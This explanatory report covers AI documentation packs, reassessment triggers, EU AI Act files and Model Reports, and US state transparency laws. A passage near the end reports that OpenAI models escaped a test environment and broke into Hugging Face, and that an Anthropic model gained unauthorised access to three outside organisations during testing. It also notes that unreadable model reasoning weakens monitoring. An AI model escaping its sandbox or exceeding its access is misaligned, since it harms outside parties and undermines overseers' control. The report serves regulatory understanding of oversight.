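# Documentation packs and reassessment triggers for AI systems

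## What documentation packs and reassessment triggers are

A documentation pack is the set of records an organisation keeps about one AI system and supplies, in whole or in part, to regulators, customers or business partners. The records cover what the system is, how it was tested and secured, and why the remaining risks were accepted. A reassessment trigger is an event, measurement or date that obliges the organisation to check whether an earlier assessment still holds. Possible triggers include a new version of the underlying model, a security incident, a new group of users, and the passing of a year.

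A documentation pack describes an AI system at one moment, but AI systems change often, sometimes without the knowledge of the companies that run them. Most of the practical difficulty comes from this mismatch, because someone has to notice each change, work out which records it affects and decide what to test again.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is the trained component of an AI system. A large language model, for instance, takes in text and predicts what should follow. A model is of little use until someone builds a system around it, and EU law makes a similar distinction between the two. In its published answers on the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, the European Commission quotes the Act's recital that models need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems.

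People use a configured system, not a model alone. The system includes the model and the prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting in which it runs. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy such systems, Srivastava (2026) explains why the difference matters. A model can score well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and then go into service with a tool that moves money, a source of untrusted text and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also counts filters, caching and routing (the rules that send each request to one model or another) as easily overlooked parts of the configuration.

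Tests can partly show how much a model's surroundings matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored tests on six leading models, both on their own and inside three kinds of scaffold, meaning software that wraps a model and organises its work into steps. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety scores by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered the scores by 7.3 points. Some of that drop may come from question format, because the splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and a format change can shift a score by 5 to 20 points without any change in the model's underlying safety. The effect also varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score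 by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Either result would have been hard to predict from tests of the bare model, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

Several companies usually contribute to one AI system. For example, a small firm might license a language model from a large developer and add a prompt, a content filter and a library of articles. It then sells the resulting chatbot to a chain of gyms to answer members' questions about diet and exercise.

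The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines these companies' legal roles by what they do. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and fit into many systems. The chatbot firm is also a provider, because it sells a system under its own name, and a downstream provider, because it built that system on another company's model. The Act's definition of a downstream provider also covers companies that build on their own models, but the term is more useful when two companies are involved. The gym chain is the deployer.

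Knowledge is split the same way. The developer knows how it trained the model, the firm knows what the prompt and the filter do, and only the gym chain can see who is typing. None of them could write a complete pack alone, which is one reason companies have to share these records.

### What a pack holds

Lists of what belongs in a pack vary less than one might expect. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports that many public commenters wanted developers to record design choices, system controls, training data, the data a system uses in operation, and test results for each version. Together with the security and approval records that organisations also keep, this material falls into five groups.

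- Description. The exact configured system, with version numbers, and its intended purpose, meaning the use, setting and conditions for which the provider says the system is meant. For the chatbot that would be questions about diet and exercise from adult gym members.
- Data and training. Where the training data came from, how the developer prepared it, and what the running system draws on, such as the library of articles. A downstream provider can fill in only part of this group and depends on the model's provider for the rest.
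- Evaluations. What testers tried, under which conditions, how often the system failed and in what way.
- Security. Who can reach the system and change it, and what happened when specialists attacked it, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the chatbot would later read.
- Decisions and their reasons. Who approved the system, on what evidence, which risks they accepted, with what conditions and until when.

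Decisions are probably the hardest group to reconstruct later, because nobody can rerun a meeting the way an engineer can rerun a test. Deployers also have documentation to write. One commenter whom NTIA quotes wanted them to record what they deployed, what had changed since development, and any problems they met.

Packs often contain evidence records and risk registers. An evidence record is one stored result, such as that of an evaluation or a penetration test (an attack that the organisation itself commissions), with the version, conditions, date and owner attached. A risk register is a maintained list of identified risks, with references to the evidence on each. The technical file and the Model Report are larger documents that matter particularly in the EU. "Technical file" is short for what the Act calls technical documentation, which it requires from the provider of a high-risk system,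 meaning a system for certain listed sensitive purposes or a safety component of a regulated product. In a Model Report, a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes a model's risk assessment and mitigations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

### Why the evidence ages

Reassessment is necessary because a test result supports a claim only for the version, conditions and period of the test.

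Before launch, the chatbot firm ran 400 test conversations with testers posing as adult gym members, and a nutritionist judged 396 of the answers acceptable. Some months later, the gym chain opened its membership, including access to the chatbot, to people aged 13 to 17. No one changed the model, the prompt or the filter. When a 14-year-old now asks how to lose five kilos before a swimming competition, the chatbot gives the plan for fast weight loss that the nutritionist had approved for a 40-year-old man.

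The 396 good answers are still good, but they are no longer evidence of how the chatbot will answer the people now using it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that benchmark scores often fail to predict how a system performs in real deployments, because safety there depends on who is using it and what for. The old results don't show that the chatbot is dangerous for teenagers either. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that mismatched evidence leaves a broader claim unsupported but doesn't show that the system is unreliable. The chatbot may be fine with teenagers, but the firm doesn't know yet.

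*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* separates three things that can change: the configuration, the conditions of use, and the standard by which testers judge an answer correct. Each change can undermine a different part of an assessment. In the gym case, the configuration stayed the same but the other two changed, since advice judged correct for an adult may be wrong for a child. Testers would need new scoring rules as well as new questions written in teenage voices.

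A change in the task can have the same effect as a change of users. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a medical example: evidence that a system drafts acceptable messages for a clinician to review does not establish that it can safely advise patients on its own. The software might be identical in both uses, but in the second no clinician reviews its output.

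More often, the technology changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining, refreshed data, updated scaffolds and newly connected tools among the changes that can invalidate static evidence. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.) Some changes are hard to see from outside. Google's cloud service offers a name for its Gemini models that always points to the latest stable version, so software that uses that name may be running a different model by autumn than it was in spring. *Silent Updates* (2026), which uses this example, also found that six of nine providers document substantial re-evaluation at major releases. Evidence about the new model therefore often exists, but the customer has trouble knowing which results apply to the model now in use.

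*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls the general problem "evidence decay" and traces it in AI agents (systems that take actions through tools) to three recurring sources. An agent's memory or the documents it retrieves may drift, its tools may change version or format, and its workload or environment may shift. A claim made at release can become outdated without the system failing a release test, either because nobody runs the test any more or because the test still passes but no longer measures what matters.

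### From a risk to a reassessment

The records become useful when they form a chain: risk, claim, evidence, decision, change, reassessment. The gym chatbot can be followed along it.

The risk is that the chatbot gives weight-loss advice that injures someone. Nobody can test that as stated, so the firm turns it into a testable claim that a nutritionist will find at least 98 answers in 100 acceptable when adult members ask about losing weight. The 400 conversations are the evidence. A named manager then makes the decision to launch for adult members for one year, with a monthly review of complaints. The change is the lower age limit. If the records are linked properly, someone can start from the words "adult members" in the claim, see that the change affects it, and follow the links to the evidence and the decision that now need to be reviewed. That review is the reassessment, and it might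 require a new set of conversations but not a new penetration test.

Organisations are most likely to skip the claim. A file that holds a risk ("harmful advice") and a test report ("396 of 400") looks complete without it. People notice the gap only when something changes and nobody can say what the test was supposed to establish, or for whom.

The pack also needs a separate place for the decision. Srivastava observes that even complete test results do not settle whether to deploy a system, how long to rely on the conclusion, or what to do when a component changes. Someone with authority has to decide these things and record the answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* reaches much the same conclusion through questions for a regulator: what claim will support the decision, why the evidence applies in this case, and when reliance must change.

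The two works arrive at similar chains, which is mildly reassuring, but they agree only about what is sensible, and this isn't evidence about outcomes. Srivastava acknowledges that most of the framework's components are standard practice and that none of its new proposals has been tested empirically.

The Act also links reassessment to change. For high-risk systems it uses the term "substantial modification", which roughly means an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

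### Where the practice comes from

Most of these practices predate AI. European product-safety law has long required manufacturers to keep a file showing why a product is safe, which the 1989 machinery directive called a technical construction file. The AI Act's technical file derives from this requirement. Software engineering contributed change control, which involves numbering versions and reviewing and recording each change before release. The IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard for planning this work in 1983.

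The idea that someone other than a model's builder should validate it, and that it should be validated again later, came from banking, which has the most mature tradition of model validation. US regulators were issuing examination guidance on credit-scoring models by 1997, and from 2011 a broader framework governed how banks managed the risk of relying on models. It called for validation before use, continued monitoring, comparison of predictions with outcomes, and documented decisions about changes. Three US agencies withdrew both documents on 17 April 2026 and replaced them with new guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Srivastava notes that a footnote excludes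 generative AI and AI agents from the guidance.

Machine-learning researchers added their own formats. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a set of questions in 2018 about where a dataset came from and what uses it suits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, followed in 2019 with short summaries of a model's intended uses and test results. Each format covers a single component, either a dataset or a model, while a documentation pack has to cover the whole configured system.

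### What EU law requires on 6 December 2026

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted on 8 July 2026, moved several application dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects these changes.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, rules on staff AI literacy, and the original prohibitions |
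| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
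| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

On 6 December 2026, everything down to the fourth row applies, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet. The postponed requirements include the duty to keep a Technical file. Providers of general-purpose models already have duties, but those whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

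The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Companies therefore cannot yet benefit fully from the law's presumption that a high-risk system that conforms to the official standards meets the matching requirements.

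Little of this would affect the chatbot firm. Fitness advice is probably outside the high-risk list, so the firm's main duty under the Act would be to tell members they are talking to a machine. The European Commission still cites an estimate, made when the Act was first proposed, that 85% of AI systems would have no obligations under it. When such systems have documentation packs, it is usually because a customer demands them, another law requires them or the company is being cautious.

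Under the European Union regulation, the high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant new date only if its design changes significantly after that date. If one unit was lawfully on the market before then, later units of the same type and model are also covered by this grace period as long as the design stays the same. After a significant design change, the provider must comply in full, including with the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the regulation's requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not changed.

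## What regulators can ask to see

The AI Act's most detailed record is the technical file for high-risk systems, which no authority can demand yet. Providers don't need one until December 2027 at the earliest, although those who wait may struggle to explain their early design choices. The Act's duties on general-purpose models are already enforceable, and the AI Office has been sending developers formal requests for information since late August. California and New York rely much more on publication.

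### The technical file for high-risk systems

A provider must write the technical file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the file has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to check this.

A company that sells software for ranking warehouse job applications would need a file covering the nine points in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

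1. General description. This covers the intended purpose, the version and how it relates to earlier ones, the hardware and other software involved, the user interface and the instructions for deployers. An inspector can compare it with what customers actually do. If the stated purpose is ranking warehouse applicants and a customer is using the software to choose managers, the old test results may say little about that use.
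2. Development. The provider describes its methods, any third-party models it used, its design choices and assumptions, the architecture, the training data, human oversight, planned changes, testing and cybersecurity. An inspector can check, for example, whether the people who labelled the training data were simply recording which applicants past managers had liked.
3. Monitoring, functioning and control. The provider states how accurate the system is, including for particular groups of people, and which harmful side effects it can foresee. If the software ranks older applicants less accurately, this is where an inspector can find out whether the company knew.
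4. Choice of metrics. The software might predict very accurately whom a recruiter would shortlist and still be poor at finding people who can do the job. The company has to explain why its measure of success is the right one.
5. Risk management. An inspector can see whether the company had identified a risk before the first complaint about it, and what it did.
6. Changes. A record of relevant changes over the system's life helps an inspector work out which version rejected a particular applicant.
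7. Standards. The provider lists the official standards it followed or, where it followed none, describes in detail how it met the requirements. With most of those standards unfinished, this could become a long part of the file.
8. Declaration of conformity. In this document the provider formally takes responsibility for the system's compliance.
9. Monitoring after sale. An inspector can judge whether anyone would notice if the rankings got worse.

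The second and sixth points are most useful together. Annex IV requires test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. An inspector can question the people who signed and compare the dates with the record of changes. If the company replaced the language model behind its rankings in March and its last signed test for discrimination dates from January, the inspector can tell without running the software that there has been no signed test since the change.

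The record of changes covers only relevant changes "made by the provider", and the provider initially decides which changes are relevant. If a model supplier updates its model without telling anyone, the company selling the ranking software may have nothing to record.

Providers of recruitment software and most other systems on the sensitive-use list assess their own compliance. No outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale, so a national authority will usually see it only if it asks, perhaps after a complaint. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that governments authorise to check products, get involved before sale for some biometric systems and many regulated products. A provider of AI in a regulated product keeps one combined set of documents for the Act and the product law.

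The Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, access to a provider's training and testing data as well as its documentation. They can also demand source code, but only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess compliance and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

Small firms may supply the Annex IV material in a simplified way. The 2026 amendments extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies with fewer than 750 staff that are somewhat above the EU's limits for small and medium-sized enterprises. The Council of the European Union says the extension is meant to help growing firms that would otherwise move abruptly to the rules for large ones. The Commission must produce a simplified form, which firms choosing this route must use and notified bodies must accept. The amendment shortens the paperwork but keeps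 all nine points, and a small firm's system still has to meet the same requirements. Firms that want more detailed help can use national guidance such as the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models keep a different set of documents, which Annex XI of the Act describes. Its first section applies to all such providers, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*). Free and open-source models are exempt under certain conditions unless they pose systemic risk, a category that covers the most capable models.

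Some items are simple facts with legal consequences. The release date determines whether the provider has until August 2027 to comply, and the licence helps determine whether the open-source exemption applies. The amount of computation used in training shows whether the model has passed the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Annex XI also requires the model's intended tasks, the provider's acceptable-use policy, the architecture, the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the kinds of input and output.

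The provider has to describe the training process and the main design choices, with reasons. It also has to say where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. This information could help the AI Office examine a copyright complaint, or help a national authority trace a fault in the ranking software back to the underlying model. The provider must also report the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Regulators can use that figure to compare models, but it can't show a breach by itself because the Act sets no limit on energy use.

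The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of meeting these duties, puts the items into a standard Model Documentation Form, which marks each one for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. A company that signs the Code must have the information ready when it releases the model, but it sends the items marked for the AI Office and national authorities only on request. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office must make that request, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items strictly necessary for its task at the time.

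National authorities have to go through the AI Office as well. If an authority were investigating the ranking software and suspected the language model inside it, the authority would ask the AI Office, which would then ask the model's developer. The developer must reply within the period set in the request, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. This protects companies from speculative requests, but it also requires officials to have a fairly good idea of what they are looking for before they ask.

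Developers of models with systemic risk keep further documents for the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the part of the Code written for these companies, lists detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety measures. Companies have to write these descriptions in advance and keep them up to date. They must also keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment, which the AI Office can ask about, but they can compile this information when asked instead of keeping it in one place. Compiling it later takes less work but makes the quality of the underlying records matter more.

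### The Model Report

Code signatories whose models have systemic risk send the AI Office a Model Report without being asked. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms that concern the Commission, including chemical and biological incidents, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

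The chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta said in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. A company that doesn't sign still has the Act's duties but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

The report begins with a description of the model (Measure 7.1 of the Code). The developer explains how it built the model, what the model can do and tends to do, how the model differs from the company's other models, and which versions are in use. The developer also supplies the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user types anything) and a specification of how the model should behave, including topics it should refuse to help with. The AI Office can use this description to tell which version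 a test covered and to check whether the model behaves as the developer intended.

The central part of the report is the developer's reasons for going ahead, which Measure 7.2 covers. The developer must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so that the AI Office can watch for them after release.

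A developer might consider its model safe to release because the model completed 20% of the steps in a test of laboratory skills, below the company's limit of 50%. The AI Office can examine whether the 30-point margin allows enough for users who are better than the testers at getting results out of the model. It can't compare the 50% with an official limit, because the Code lets each company define its own criteria for acceptable risk in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how the company manages these risks. Officials can challenge a weak criterion, but two companies could set different limits and both comply with the Code.

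Under Measure 7.3, the developer provides all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explains the tasks, the scoring and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. It also describes elicitation, the work testers did to bring out the model's full abilities, because a low score is weak evidence if they made little effort. For the same reason, the report compares the risks when safety measures are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out everything they can from the model.

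For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. These let officials read what the model did instead of relying on a score. They might find that an automatic grader had counted a refusal as a failure to solve the problem, which would make a capable model look harmless.

Five samples will reliably reveal only common faults. If a grader misjudged half of the answers, five random samples would have a 97% chance of including at least one error. If it misjudged one answer in ten, the chance would fall to 41% (1 − 0.9^5), and officials would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for more samples, and it probably should for any close decision. Developers must also include any run that materially affected their understanding of a risk, even if it wasn't randomly selected.

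On security, the developer names the attackers it intends to defend against, such as criminal groups or its own employees, and describes its defences. The Code lists specific measures, and a company that departs from them has to explain how its alternative achieves the same end. The AI Office can therefore check the defences against a stated goal. The developer also has to describe the limitations of its safety measures and outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, which gives officials earlier notice than they usually get from a product file.

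Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as confidentiality allows. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer has to explain why one of the Code's exceptions applied. The reports let the AI Office compare the developer's account with someone else's, though how useful this is depends on who the evaluators are and how much access they had. The AI Office held a workshop on this problem, which led to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

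Measure 7.5 concerns developments that could affect risk well beyond one product. For example, a developer might have found a cheaper way to train across many sites, or noticed that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Harder-to-follow reasoning would weaken any safety measure that depends on reading it, quite possibly at other companies too.

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7), redacted only where national security law requires it. It must provide updates within five business days of approving them internally. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report. The interim report contains the justification and the wider developments but can omit the evaluation results. For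 up to three weeks after release, officials may therefore have the argument that a model is safe without the evidence for it. Even when the report is on time, the Code doesn't require the company to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

The public sees less than regulators do, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details.

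### State laws and company reports in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

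A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the main check is whether the company did what it said it would do. A broken promise to run a specific test before every release is easier to prove than a broken promise of "appropriate testing", which gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

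The developer also publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report states the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they removed. SB 53 doesn't require them to hand over test transcripts comparable to the EU's random samples.

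Unlike the EU, California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An EU Model Report also describes internal use, but it isn't due until the model goes on the market, and a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before then.

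New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it close to the Californian law. Like that law, it relies on published frameworks and transparency reports from large developers. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

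Leading developers were publishing such reports before either law. OpenAI and Anthropic release system cards with their major models, which describe tests, safeguards and known problems, often at much greater length than SB 53 requires. Google publishes model cards and, for some models, separate reports under its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's risk reports set out the threats, capabilities and safeguards behind its judgement of overall risk, and its February 2026 policy committed it to publishing them every three to six months. These documents can help regulators, particularly when a company has published a claim that its internal records don't support. But the company chooses most of what goes into them, so a system card that reports no bad results is weak evidence that there were none.

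| Document | Main content | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | Purpose, design, data, signed tests, risk management, changes | National authorities on request; notified bodies where their review is required | Ready before sale; duties start December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU general-purpose model documentation | Model properties, training process, data, computation, energy | AI Office on request; national authorities through it; selected items to downstream providers | Ready at release |
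| EU Model Report | Justification of risk, evaluations and samples, safeguards, security, external reports | AI Office; published summary where necessary | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| SB 53 framework | Methods for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| SB 53 transparency report | Uses and restrictions; summaries of risk assessments from large developers | Public | By release of a new or substantially modified model |
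| SB 53 internal-use summary | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office |
| RAISE Act documents | Framework and transparency reports similar to California's | Mainly the public; oversight by a state office | From 1 January 2027 |
| System card | Tests, safeguards and known problems of a model | Public | Usually at release |
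| Anthropic risk report | Overall argument about risks and safeguards | Public, with redactions | Every three to six months |

### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office does most of this work on the Commission's behalf.

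The Commission can start by requesting documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand technical access and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require changes. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding documents or supplying misleading information as well as for a dangerous model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the same powers as they took effect.

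Regulators need staff to read these documents. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A single Model Report may contain dozens of evaluations, and checking even a few of them properly could take a small team weeks.

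The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". They asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

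"Simple" probably has a legal meaning here. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. It must answer if the request is made by formal decision. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that member states considered a similar rule for the AI Office while negotiating the 2026 amendments. That was a negotiating text, so it doesn't settle what a developer risks by ignoring one of the August letters.

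In the most serious case so far, OpenAI disclosed in the summer that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

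Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, has said broadly, without naming companies, that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These subjects overlap with the Model Report, but a description of defences written before an incident may not explain why they failed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October, which suggests a second round after the August letters, although the accounts may partly describe the same correspondence.

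On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them in December or January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. A formal investigation would be the first known case under the Act's model rules to result from documents that officials considered inadequate.

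The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside its scope. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are doubtful about how far the Act's powers extend. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

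The Code partly supports the Commission, because signatories recognise that they should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope. Much may depend on whether the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on the market when the tests took place. If they weren't, no Model Report was due, and the AI Office may have had little information about those models beyond what the companies chose to send.

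## What customers and partners receive

Regulators can order a company to hand over its documents, but a customer gets only what the law entitles it to and whatever the supplier is willing to publish or promise. The customer has to judge from this whether the system suits a particular use.

A warehouse operator that wants to buy the ranking software might have many applicants who write in a second language, so it can learn little from a good average score. It needs to know whose applications the supplier used to test the software, where the rankings went wrong, who can read the applicants' data and how it will find out when the software changes. The supplier has to ask the developer of its language model similar questions.

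*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists what suppliers may need to pass on, including average performance, how much performance varies between settings, events that make it worse, the scope of testing, and known faults and vulnerabilities. Schnurr acknowledges that a company can test its finished product without this information, but having it helps the company find the cause of a weakness.

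### Instructions for high-risk systems

From 2 December 2027, the warehouse operator will be entitled to some of this information because recruitment software counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the provider's instructions for use must contain. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect and what may reduce it, and the foreseeable uses or misuses that could threaten people's health, safety or rights. They must also explain how staff should oversee the system, how to collect and read its logs, and what maintenance and software updates it needs.

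According to *Recital 72*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the instructions for a system are meant to let deployers evaluate how it functions and understand its strengths and limitations. Suppose the instructions for recruitment software show that its assessments match those of experienced recruiters on 91% of applications, but on only 78% of those by people writing in a second language. The deployer could then have a person read every application by a second-language writer.

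The operator might not get the 78% figure, however. Article 13 requires figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the provider is the first to judge when that is. A provider of recruitment software would probably struggle to defend leaving them out. The list also doesn't include the signed test reports in the technical file, so the operator learns that the score is 91% but may not learn how many applications the provider tested or who judged them.

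The instructions must also describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider predetermined at the first conformity assessment. The operator may therefore know from the start that the provider will retrain the software every quarter, but not how each retraining will affect the software's rankings.

The gym chain has no such right, because its chatbot is outside the high-risk rules. It has to rely on its contract.

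### Information about the underlying model

The chatbot firm and the ranking company are both downstream providers. The Act already entitles them to information from the developer of their language model, unless the model is old enough that its developer has until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer's documentation to give downstream providers a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations. The documentation must also contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Many of these are basic facts that the AI Office can also request, such as the model's licence and architecture. The list also covers the tools needed to integrate the model and the type and origin of its training data.

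None of these items is a test result, so a developer could supply them all without saying how often its model invents facts. However, it would then struggle to show that it had explained the model's limitations.

Developers that use the Code's *Model Documentation Form* give downstream providers less information than they give the AI Office. Downstream providers see the number of parameters only as a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. They also see broad categories of training data and a general description of how the developer cleaned it. Only authorities receive details of the training process, the reasons for design choices, the amount of computation and the measures against bias in the training data. The ranking company would probably find the bias measures more useful than anything else on the form.

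The company can ask for more information. Signatories of the Code must publish a contact point for such requests and answer within a reasonable time, which is no more than 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. The request must be for information that the downstream provider needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

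The chatbot firm could use this procedure to ask how the model answers teenagers who want to lose weight. If the developer has never tested that, "we don't know" may be a complete answer, because the Code requires signatories to provide information and doesn't mention running new tests. The firm would at least know it had to test this itself.

The exemption for free and open-source models also covers these duties, but customers can run these models on their own machines and examine them directly, which partly makes up for having less documentation.

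For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 25* also requires the provider and each supplier of a model, tool or service used in the system to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then share technical documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out such a change.

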